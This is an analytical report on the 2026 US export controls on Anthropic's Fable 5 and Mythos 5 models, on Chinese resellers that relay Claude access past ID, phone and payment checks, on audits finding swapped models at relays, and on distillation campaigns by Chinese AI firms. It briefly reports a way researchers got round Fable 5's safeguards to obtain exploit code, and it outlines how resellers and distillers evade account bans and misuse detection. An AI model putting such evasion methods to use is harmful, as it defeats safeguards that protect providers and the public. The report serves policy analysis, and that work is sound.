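On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the US Commerce Department. The department uses these letters to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

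The concern was that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the order kept very little from foreign attackers, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

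The government had no inspectors checking who used Claude and relied on Anthropic to turn foreigners away. The letter threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties if it failed, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. But Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, because phone numbers and billing addresses do not reveal citizenship and the company had asked only some users for ID. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

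The resellers lost Fable 5 too, because their requests ended up at the same service. The shutdown stopped all unauthorised use, but only by stopping lawful use as well.

More than 120 security and technology professionals soon asked the government to lift the order, as PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, also sent questions to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

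By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July the head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require it.

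### Is using a model an export?

Export law can apply to information shared within the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technical plans to a Russian colleague, the law may treat that as an export to Russia, known as a deemed export. The June letter applied this idea to people who use a model.

The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds for its order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for that concern. But the order also covered Canadians and New Zealanders, and the firm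 knows of no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreigner.

A user also probably receives no technology. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code. The department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it.

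The department's best reply may be that distillation lets users copy a model's abilities without its files. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with ordinary software. Companies sell programs in a form that computers can run but people can hardly read. A patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from that form, but the deemed-export rule still exempts it. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter more for a model, though the comparison is weaker if distillation is cheap.

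In mid-2026, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that the department does not already have this power. The firm also suggests that the department could publish technical thresholds for dangerous models, so that all developers would know in advance when the rules apply. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary process for developers to work with the government before a release. Later that month, another developer followed a similar process, giving its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

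### Breaking a contract and breaking the law

A developer in Beijing who uses Claude through a reseller breaks Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic can close the account and could in theory sue for breach of contract, but it cannot fine or imprison anyone. Breaking the terms is not in itself a crime, though paying with a stolen card is.

Export law puts the main burden on the company that supplies the model. If Anthropic had knowingly given a foreigner unlicensed access to Fable 5 during the order, the government could have punished the company. The maximum criminal penalty for a wilful violation is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. Business customers may be at risk too. Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a company might break the law if foreign employees reached a controlled model through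 an internal tool.

The two sets of rules also exclude different people. The terms depend on location and ownership, while the June order depended largely on nationality.

| Person | Anthropic's terms | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Russian citizen living in New Zealand | Allowed | Barred |
| Chinese citizen who is a permanent resident of the United States | Allowed | Allowed |
| American in Texas who works for a US company with a Chinese owner | Barred at work | Allowed |
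| American living in Moscow | Barred | Unclear, because the letter also covered sending a model abroad |

Anyone estimating unauthorised use has to specify whose rule defines it, because a change in the rules changes W, the number of excluded people who want access. W rose when the government's order excluded most of the world for 18 days in June, and fell again when the government lifted it.

### What the checks cost lawful users

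In late October 2026, people with Russian passports began to report losing their Claude accounts after an identity check. One paying customer wrote on Reddit that they lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa and used Claude for work. Anthropic suspended the account immediately after the customer submitted a Russian passport, two days after taking a subscription payment, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). People in Georgia and Armenia with Russian documents described similar experiences.

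New Zealand is a supported country, and Anthropic's published rules do not list Russian citizenship as a reason for suspension. Nobody has shown that the passports caused these bans. One user in Georgia shared a message saying that automated systems had found many signals of a violation and that staff had reviewed them. An old login from Russia might be such a signal, and a ban triggered by it would look the same to the user as a ban for nationality.

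These cases differ from the bans that began on 1 October, which The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reported from Russia itself. Anthropic's terms already excluded those users, yet one had paid $200 a month for more than a year, which suggests that the earlier checks did not work well.

The rules also confused people. On 11 November Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies abroad, but Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) notes that the rule had existed since the previous year. One person with a Chinese passport passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second check on 12 November, while others with Chinese passports passed and kept theirs.

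By 12 November Anthropic had not published how many people it had checked or banned, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often it makes mistakes. Even an accurate system could make many. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 100,000 of which belong to people the rules exclude, and its automated system flags 90 per cent of those 100,000 and 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 90,000 excluded users and 99,000 lawful ones, so more than half of the people flagged would be lawful users.

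That is a reason to ask for ID before banning anyone. An Anthropic spokesperson made roughly this argument in June, saying the checks let a small group of flagged users appeal and keep their accounts, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Anthropic's help page lists more occasions for ID checks, including routine ones. An appeal helps only if the document settles the question, and a passport shows that someone is Russian but not that they live in New Zealand.

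Lawful users also give up some privacy. The policy that took effect on 8 July allows Anthropic to ask for an ID scan, a selfie and a template of the user's face. Anthropic says it does not train models on this data, and that the images stay on Persona's systems, where Anthropic staff can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. This limits the number of copies, but users have to trust two companies instead of one with facial data, which they can't easily change, as they could a password, if it is stolen.

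The June order caused the broadest disruption, because it took Fable 5 away from every customer without warning. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with staff in Canada, had made Fable 5 an essential part of its product. It sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's legal powers. The new safeguards that helped end the order also affect users, since Anthropic says they flag harmless requests more often during routine coding.

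### The case for the controls, and against them

The controls are easiest to justify for Mythos 5. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. A single hostile user could do a lot of damage, and relatively few people need the version with fewer safeguards. It makes sense to vet those few and turn everyone else away, as long as enough people who defend hospitals, banks and power grids get access.

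The argument is weaker for general-purpose models, where the controls inconvenience many people and the people they exclude have alternatives. The co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the same week the ID checks began. He did not know whether the new checks had caused the cut-off. By the end of the weekend he was using Codex, a similar tool from OpenAI, whose rules also exclude customers in China. This is only one case, but it is what displacement would look like. Chinese companies have also gained customers at home. The absence of American products has encouraged the growth of Chinese models, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

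Supporters can answer that a control can be useful without stopping everyone, because it makes access more expensive and less reliable and gives the provider grounds to close accounts. ID checks may do more, because someone who has failed one cannot get back in just by buying a new phone number. Penalties tied to migrants' fingerprints reduced repeat arrests for a similar reason. However, the Border Patrol took prints from the person it had caught, while the face Anthropic sees may belong to someone a broker hired.

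Qian objects that each new check has created a business in getting around it, and that this business also makes dangerous users harder to find. A provider can watch for suspicious behaviour only if it can connect requests to a person. When requests arrive through a reseller, the provider sees the reseller's address, and a harmful request may look like any other from a busy account. Qian says that if the provider bans that account, the suppliers behind it can set up another within hours.

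## How do resellers sell access where it is banned?

A transfer station is a server outside China that passes a customer's requests to Claude or another blocked model and returns the answers. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, the main Chinese payment apps, and doesn't need a foreign bank card or a VPN (a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country). Like Anthropic, the station charges by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Qian reports that one yuan usually buys tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is about 14 per cent of the official price. Prices usually range from 10 to 30 per cent of the official price.

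Resellers advertise access at a discount. One would expect a premium, because smugglers on the Mexican border charged more as enforcement tightened.

### A chain of small businesses

Qian, who works at the Oxford China Policy Lab, pieced together this account of the trade from public discussions, desk research and informal conversations. The transfer station buys from several kinds of suppliers. Some merchants register Anthropic accounts in bulk or buy them from other people. Others rent out foreign phone numbers or sell payment cards, and a few programmers study Anthropic's software for changes in how it detects abuse. The transfer station spreads its customers' requests over a pool of accounts and tries to replace each account before Anthropic flags it. Its customers include lone developers, companies, and firms that build the access into their own apps. Some are resellers who buy wholesale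 and sell to individuals on Taobao, a large Chinese online marketplace.

A single ban does little because almost nobody runs the whole chain, and most participants handle only one or two steps. If Anthropic closes one account, the station sends the next request through another. If Anthropic closes all of a station's accounts, the merchants still have accounts to sell and customers still want Claude, so somebody else can connect them. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) notes that most stations run one of two free, open-source programs, which lawful businesses also use to share requests among several accounts.

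Anthropic also depends on other companies to help stop resellers, and they don't always do so. According to *free tokens for sale*, the security company Okta reported one reseller of Claude to Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the reseller's main site, but by 16 July 2026 it had declined to act against the reseller's second address.

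The chain is more vulnerable to changes that affect every supplier at once. A station can replace a banned account, but it could not replace free credits if AI companies stopped giving them away. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June was one such change.

### Does each new check create a trade in evading it?

Qian claims, citing four examples, that each new check has produced its own trade in evasion. People use relay servers to get around the block on Chinese locations, rented numbers for the phone check, card merchants for the foreign card requirement, and forged images or paid stand-ins for the selfie check.

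The pairs are plausible, but "produced" is too strong for most of them. Spammers and card fraudsters also need phone numbers and payment cards, so these trades would exist without Anthropic's checks, although the checks brought them new customers.

The evidence is thinnest for selfie checks, the newest control. Qian published in early May 2026, only weeks after they began. The market she documents in other people's biometric data involves Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans irises. Sellers offered scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. She relies on informal conversations and desk research for Claude.

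A check can also deter people who are able to evade it, because evasion costs money. Suppose a borrowed identity costs a reseller $30. If Anthropic checked everybody, a reseller who opens accounts only to collect the $5 of free credit that Anthropic gives new API customers would lose $25 on each one, which would end that business. The check would barely affect a reseller who gets $3,000 worth of requests through an account before Anthropic closes it, since the identity would cost only 1 per cent of that. But Anthropic checks only some users, so even a reseller who collects free credit can abandon the accounts that Anthropic challenges and keep the rest.

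Identity checks may push some of the trade elsewhere. In a July 2026 investigation, quoted at length in skybrian's post *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, Matt Lenhard suspects that abuse will shift from the AI companies to the businesses that build products on their models. A shop's support chatbot, for example, may answer any question a stranger sends it, at the shop's expense. Willison, who commented on the investigation, has been reluctant to put his own AI programs online for this reason. Such a shift would resemble the displacement seen on the border, but Lenhard calls it a hunch and gives no figures.

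### Where the discount comes from

Chinese developers call the business "one fish, three meals" because resellers profit from cheap access, from giving customers less than they paid for, and from the record of what customers typed. The evidence is stronger for some of these practices than for others.

| How the price gets so low | Who bears the cost | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Free credits for new accounts | AI and cloud companies | One reseller openly describes it |
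| Flat-price subscriptions split among many users | AI companies | Developers say so, but nobody has measured it |
| Student and company discounts, unused allowances | AI companies | Developers say so, but nobody has measured it |
| Stolen API keys | The key's owner | Investigators have traced some cases |
| Stolen cards and reversed payments | Cardholders, banks and AI companies | Several writers report it, but its share is unknown |
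| A cheaper model under a better one's name | The buyer | Tests give strong signs of it at some services |
| Extra tokens on the bill | The buyer | Researchers confirmed it at one relay, but not the cause |
| Sale of customers' logs | The buyer | Developers say so, but nobody has verified it |

The evidence that resellers use free credits is unusually direct. One reseller that Okta examined says on its website that it pools accounts holding bonus credit and charges 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. Its advertisements mention the $100 that Amazon's cloud service gives new customers. A configuration mistake let Okta see that the reseller had 881 users. A second reseller, with fewer than 1,000 users, said it used credits meant for start-ups. An example answer in its documentation carried an identifier typical of Google's cloud, although none of the answers in Okta's test did. Okta sells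 protection against fake sign-ups, so it has a commercial reason to stress resellers' use of free credits.

Stolen keys cost a station even less. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which thieves fed exposed keys into a transfer station within minutes. The charges reached nearly $1 million before the victims noticed and stopped them. In some cases the team traced large numbers of requests to sites running one of the two common relay programs. Because the team sees only cases that victims pay it to investigate, its findings show that stolen keys supply some stations but not how many. Qian says the same uncertainty applies to stolen cards.

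Lenhard reports the lowest price, from a package on one operator's price-comparison site that offered $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. That is about 0.13 yuan per dollar of credit, or about 2 per cent of the official price. Lenhard mixes up the currencies when he describes it as roughly $0.13 of usage per dollar spent. The price is also only an advertised one, and a buyer has good reason to doubt that such a cheap package will deliver what it promises. According to Willison, Lenhard's main source was a Chinese forum thread.

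The claim that stations sell their logs is the most serious and the least certain. A station can read every prompt and answer that passes through it. For programming tools, this includes customers' code and long records of how Claude solved a real problem, which would be useful for training another model. Several developers told Qian's readers, in effect, that stations offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Qian writes that systematic sale of logs "remains unverified", yet later in the same article says that users' data "demonstrably enters downstream markets". The first statement fits her evidence better, because the collections of Claude's answers she points to circulate openly online, but nobody knows where they came from.

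She also argues that stations can charge 10 or even 5 per cent of the official price only because they earn income from selling logs. Okta's example weakens that argument, because a reseller can apparently charge 5 per cent using only free credits. Low prices are therefore not evidence that stations sell logs, though they may well do so.

### What buyers receive

A low price means little if the buyer gets a different model. Between September and December 2025, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany tested whether buyers get the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow APIs" for these services, which sell access to named closed models in restricted regions, use the seller's own credentials, and do not document their route to the provider.

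The team started with papers from two 2024 academic conferences and found 92 projects whose published code used a language model's API. Of these, 21 sent requests to a shadow API instead of the official one. The team then searched other public code for the same addresses and identified 17 shadow APIs that researchers had used in 187 papers. They chose three services to test because they were popular, were open to the public and sold a wide range of models. All three sold the same eight models, which made 24 endpoints, counting each model on each service as one endpoint.

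The team used fingerprinting to check which model was answering. They sent each endpoint a fixed set of prompts and compared its answers with a library of answers from known models. An endpoint failed if its answers most resembled those of a model other than the one advertised. Eleven of the 24 failed, and another three matched the right model only loosely. When the team tested the method on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly failed 3 per cent of those running the advertised model and missed 5 per cent of those running a substitute.

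SOCRadar's *Dark Token Economy* reports that models are swapped in nearly half of calls. This looks like a misreading of the audit's result, because the audit counted endpoints and did not measure how often each one swapped models.

The 11 failures are also mixed. In four, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same company, such as GPT-5 where the buyer had asked for GPT-5-mini. Another four involved DeepSeek's models, whose weights are public, so nobody in China needs a shadow API to reach them. In the other three, a closed American model looked like a small open-weight one. Two of these were GPT-5 endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model that small could hardly do so well, so either the fingerprint was wrong or the services mixed several models. The clearest swap was the GPT-4o-mini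 sold by a service that charged 9 per cent more than OpenAI. It resembled Qwen2.5-7B and did much worse at mathematics.

The most striking result came from a test based on American medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash got 83.82 per cent of the questions right through the official API and about 37 per cent through the three services. All three endpoints passed the fingerprint check for Gemini-2.5-flash, so the low scores do not show that anyone swapped the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have supplied the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money, but they could not confirm this. A real model weakened in this way would be no safer for a patient than a fake one. The three scores were almost identical, which might mean that the services shared a supplier or a setting.

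Three services are too few to represent all 17, and the team found the 17 through academic code, so they may differ from the sellers on Taobao. The audit also included no Claude model, so it cannot confirm Qian's claim that stations swap the top Claude model for cheaper ones.

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), did include Claude. In October 2026, the team bought access to Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 20 relays. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answers correctly and cheaper models usually get wrong, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different results from the official API, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 7 per cent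 of the time, so the link with price is suggestive at best. At the worst relay, Opus 5 got 41 per cent of the answers right, compared with 100 per cent through the official API. When the team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six of the nine flagged relays still gave different results.

As with the Gemini result, a wrong answer doesn't identify the model behind it, because a relay may add instructions or change settings. The test can also miss a swap. It detected only 4 per cent of simulated swaps in which a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers were replaced with those of Luna, a cheaper model from the same family. The relays had English websites, took credit cards or PayPal, and served the researchers in the United States, so they were quite unlike a station that takes WeChat payments from customers in Shanghai, many of whom cannot compare its answers with the official ones.

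Wu and colleagues also found that five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The team could compare charges with account balances at one of the five, and it charged for the extra tokens. This relay counted 4,418 tokens for a short question that the official API counted as 36. Most of the extra tokens were of a cheaper kind, but at the relay's own rates the input still cost about 17 times what it should have. The same surplus would add only around 1 per cent to the input cost of a 50,000-token programming request. The relay may have added hidden instructions to every request or miscounted. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, likewise found silent model swaps and departures from advertised prices in tests of ten commercial gateways.

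Buyers also risk their privacy and security. Besides the station's owner, other customers can sometimes learn something about what they send. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed in *KeyPooling* that customers whose requests go through the same upstream account may be able to find out whether somebody else has already sent a particular text. University of California researchers found 26 relays that inserted malicious code or stole credentials, including one that emptied a decoy cryptocurrency wallet, according to MEXC's *What Are Malicious LLM Routers and How Can They Steal Your Crypto?* (2026). Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to harmless programming and set-up requests. The two results are compatible, because an attacker may wait for a customer who has something worth stealing.

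### Did fees rise?

Poor quality raises the real price of access, but probably not enough to cancel the discount. Suppose a station charges 14 per cent of the official price and sends half of all requests to a worthless model. Each genuine answer then costs 28 per cent of the official price. The buyer would pay more than the official price per genuine answer only if fewer than about one in seven answers were genuine. This calculation ignores the time wasted on bad answers, which could easily matter more to a programmer than the price of tokens.

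Part of the discount may come from comparing the wrong prices. Anthropic sells a $200 monthly subscription that allows far more use than $200 would buy by the token. If a subscriber can get $2,000 worth of tokens out of it, a reseller can split the plan among several customers, charge them 15 per cent of the token price and collect $300. The customers think they have saved 85 per cent. But a customer in London could have bought the same plan for $200, so the customers in China have together paid a 50 per cent premium.

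The other part comes from access for which somebody else pays. Gathmann's formula for a smuggler's fee, P = w + qF, covered only the smuggler's work and the risk of punishment. A reseller also has to get the answers from somewhere, so the formula needs another term:

P = c + w + qF,

where c is the cost of the access itself. Take tokens with an official price of $100, and suppose a reseller needs $5 for the work and $2 for the risk. A reseller who buys the tokens honestly must charge $107. One who gets them for $8, through free credits or a stolen key, can charge $15. If a new identity check then doubles the cost of the work and the risk, the second reseller's price rises to $22. That is an increase of nearly half, and the advertisement still offers 78 per cent off.

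A discount, then, does not show whether controls have raised fees. Testing that would require prices for the same model from the same stations before and after a new check, and nobody has published them. The scattered figures show no sign of an increase, though they come from different services selling different things. Qian's range in May was 10 to 30 per cent of the official price, Okta's reseller charged 5 to 15 per cent in July, and Lenhard's advertisement that same month came to 2 per cent. All of these date from after Anthropic began its identity checks. In the CISPA audit, which took place before the checks, at least one service charged the official price for GPT-5 and seven times the official price for an older Gemini model.

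The prediction excluded discounts that come from stolen access or a disguised cheaper model, and some of these discounts clearly do. But a station that splits a subscription it has paid for is selling genuine access, and so is one that uses up free credits, even if it lied to get them. This cheap access counts against the prediction, at least for the price that buyers see. Migrants bore nearly all the burden of a harder border crossing, whereas much of the burden here falls on AI companies, people whose keys or cards were stolen, and customers who do not know what the station does with their data.

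### Many middlemen, few firms

The border evidence also suggested that organised middlemen would replace people who cross alone or with a friend's help. Middlemen are common in this market. Lenhard found price-comparison sites, commissions for people who bring in customers, and a directory of relays that holds a daily lottery for API keys. By his count, the ten busiest relays receive a combined 3.6 million visits a month. It is hard to estimate the number of customers from visits, because one person may visit many times to compare prices, and a program can use a relay all day without anyone opening its website.

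Most of the businesses seem to be small. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs, and only one service had a valid company registration in China. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. A missing registration does not prove that one person runs the service, because a group that wanted to hide would look the same. But the two resellers whose user numbers Okta saw were also small, and a large company probably could not operate for long without anybody learning who owned it.

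Chinese law may help keep transfer stations small. AI services must register with the government and pass a security assessment, and transfer stations generally do neither. Qian says the authorities tend to leave small operators alone, but the risk grows with the business. A successful station therefore has a reason to stay small, or at least look small.

This resembles the market of part-time smugglers that Gathmann described. Individuals can supply a fairly sophisticated service because they buy the difficult parts from specialists and use free software. The market as a whole, with its suppliers, wholesalers and rankings, is more organised than any one firm in it.

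It is much less clear whether these middlemen have replaced individual access. Qian still reaches Claude from mainland China through a VPN, and Anthropic has never asked her for identification. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, which may partly reflect people in China connecting through servers there, though Singapore also has many programmers. Nobody has counted how many people in China use a VPN or a friend's account and how many buy from a station, either now or before the controls tightened. The evidence supports the part of the prediction that says a market of middlemen will grow up around a ban, but it does not yet show that people have stopped getting in by themselves.

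## How much capability leaves through distillation?

Most people who buy from a transfer station want answers for their own work. An AI company can use the same kind of answers, bought from resellers or collected through its own false accounts, to distill the model without access to its weights.

### Why harmless answers can teach a model

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Distillation adjusts the weights of the second model, called the student, so that the stronger model's answers become more probable. For a question x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces

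L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

where p is the probability that the student model gives each token after the question and the answer so far. L is zero if the student was certain to write exactly this answer, and it grows with every token to which the student gave a low probability. After many thousands of examples, the student tends to handle new questions in a similar way.

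A provider may willingly answer every question used to distill its model. Programmers routinely ask Claude to fix faulty code, and a classifier built to detect requests for help with weapons or hacking isn't designed to block such ordinary coding requests. But 100,000 repaired programs also record which file the model opens first, how it reads an error message and when it checks its own work. Similarly, a visitor on an authorized factory tour can learn how to lay out a production line and take that knowledge home without customs officers detecting it.

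*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) points out that a company seeking one valuable skill can also use all its questions on it. This helps the provider a little, because narrow, repetitive traffic is easier to spot. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that a request that may look ordinary on its own no longer does when tens of thousands of variations come from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

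### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic said on 23 February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its answer.

On 10 June Anthropic wrote to the Senate Banking Committee about a fourth company, Alibaba. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), the letter attributed 28.8 million exchanges and about 25,000 fake accounts to people linked to Alibaba in just over six weeks. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies since the first disclosure and gave a far higher figure for Alibaba.

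| Published | Company | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million | – |
| February | Moonshot AI | Not stated | Over 3.4 million | – |
| February | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 | – |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
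| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| September | SenseTime, MiniMax | Not stated | No count | – |

The two Alibaba figures overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so adding them would count many exchanges twice. If the traffic reported in the June letter was spread evenly, about 6 million of its 28.8 million exchanges took place in April. The total from 22 April to the end of July would then be around 157 million, not the 180 million we get by adding the two figures.

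A widely quoted total is already out of date. It comes from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the companion page to an October report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank. The page gives 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, based only on the February and June disclosures. That total is less than a third of what Anthropic had by then attributed to Alibaba. SCSP warns that the figures are a provider's allegations, cover different periods and have no independent verification.

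Also, only some unauthorised exchanges become training examples for a student model. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as the work of its Kimi model. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar. Zhipu used most of 3 million exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its training software.

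Private data travelled in the other direction. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks worked for the Chinese military, uploaded camera footage of a person under surveillance to what looked like Kimi, but the footage went to an American company.

Chinese companies also obtained answers that these counts leave out. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from apps and routing services that logged their users. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to harvest what customers typed and received. Qian could not verify that anyone sold such logs systematically, but if Anthropic is right about SenseTime, at least one AI company bought some. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers bought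 conversations harder to stop than direct campaigns. The provider sees an ordinary user typing a question, and the sale happens afterwards.

### Did the traffic move?

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is the most quoted example of displacement, and it shows how fast a distiller can change direction. But MiniMax moved because a better teacher had become available, not because Anthropic had closed anything.

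Alibaba's response to a ban is a true case of displacement. Anthropic says the company used two main pools of fraudulent accounts and quickly shifted its traffic to the second when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Alibaba seems to have moved to a route that other companies were already using. Smugglers made the same choice when they took migrants to Douglas, which already had roads and houses.

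The totals suggest that the bans did little to reduce Alibaba's use. Assuming again that use was spread evenly, Alibaba averaged 640,000 exchanges a day until 5 June and about 2.3 million a day over the following eight weeks. However, Anthropic may have learned to recognise more of Alibaba's accounts, in which case the June figure was too low and the real increase was smaller. Anthropic has not published daily figures, which would show how long each ban interrupted the traffic and how much of it never returned.

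Zhipu's case gives more evidence of motive. Before it released its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled many of the answers. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's top model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The controls on Fable reduced what Zhipu got from Fable. How much they reduced what it got overall depends on how good the other company's model was, and Anthropic could not see most of the traffic to that model.

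Anthropic saw no attempts to distill its restricted Mythos models. Limiting access to a short list of vetted partners is a strong barrier to this kind of fraud, because a reseller with 5,000 false accounts still cannot offer Mythos. But the absence of attempts is weak evidence that the restriction works, just as the absence of traffic across the Himalayan border between India and China is weak evidence that its guards are effective. Most of the campaigns sought skill in reasoning and programming, which Claude's public models also have, and Fable 5 even shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. A company with those alternatives had little reason to try to get into Mythos.

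Anthropic seems to think that guarding Mythos won't stop others from developing similar capabilities. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) cite a Reuters report on the June letter, in which Anthropic said that distillation could speed up China's progress towards the capabilities of Mythos Preview. Nobody had tried to distill Mythos Preview directly, so the worry must be that answers from other models would help Chinese companies reach those capabilities.

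The evidence supports displacement between accounts and between models, at least among companies with the money and staff to keep trying. It doesn't show whether smaller distillers gave up, because an investigation of the largest campaigns would miss them.

### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It says that since at least late 2024 DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

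The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference is weak. A company might put a lot of effort into a useful shortcut and still owe most of its model's ability to its own engineers and to initial training on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. To show that distillation is the core, the agencies would need to estimate how good the models would be without it, and their argument from scale includes no such estimate.

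The dates for DeepSeek are also inconsistent. The advisory says DeepSeek took data from twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its V3 and R1 models, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, all after the period the advisory gives. Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, was also too late for the original R1. Of the twelve, only older members of the GPT-4 family could have supplied training data for the original R1.

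DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those and been careless with the end date. In that case, the campaigns could be real and only the description imprecise. Even so, most of the list is not evidence about the original R1, whose low reported training cost drew so much attention. The agencies call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they offer no independent estimate.

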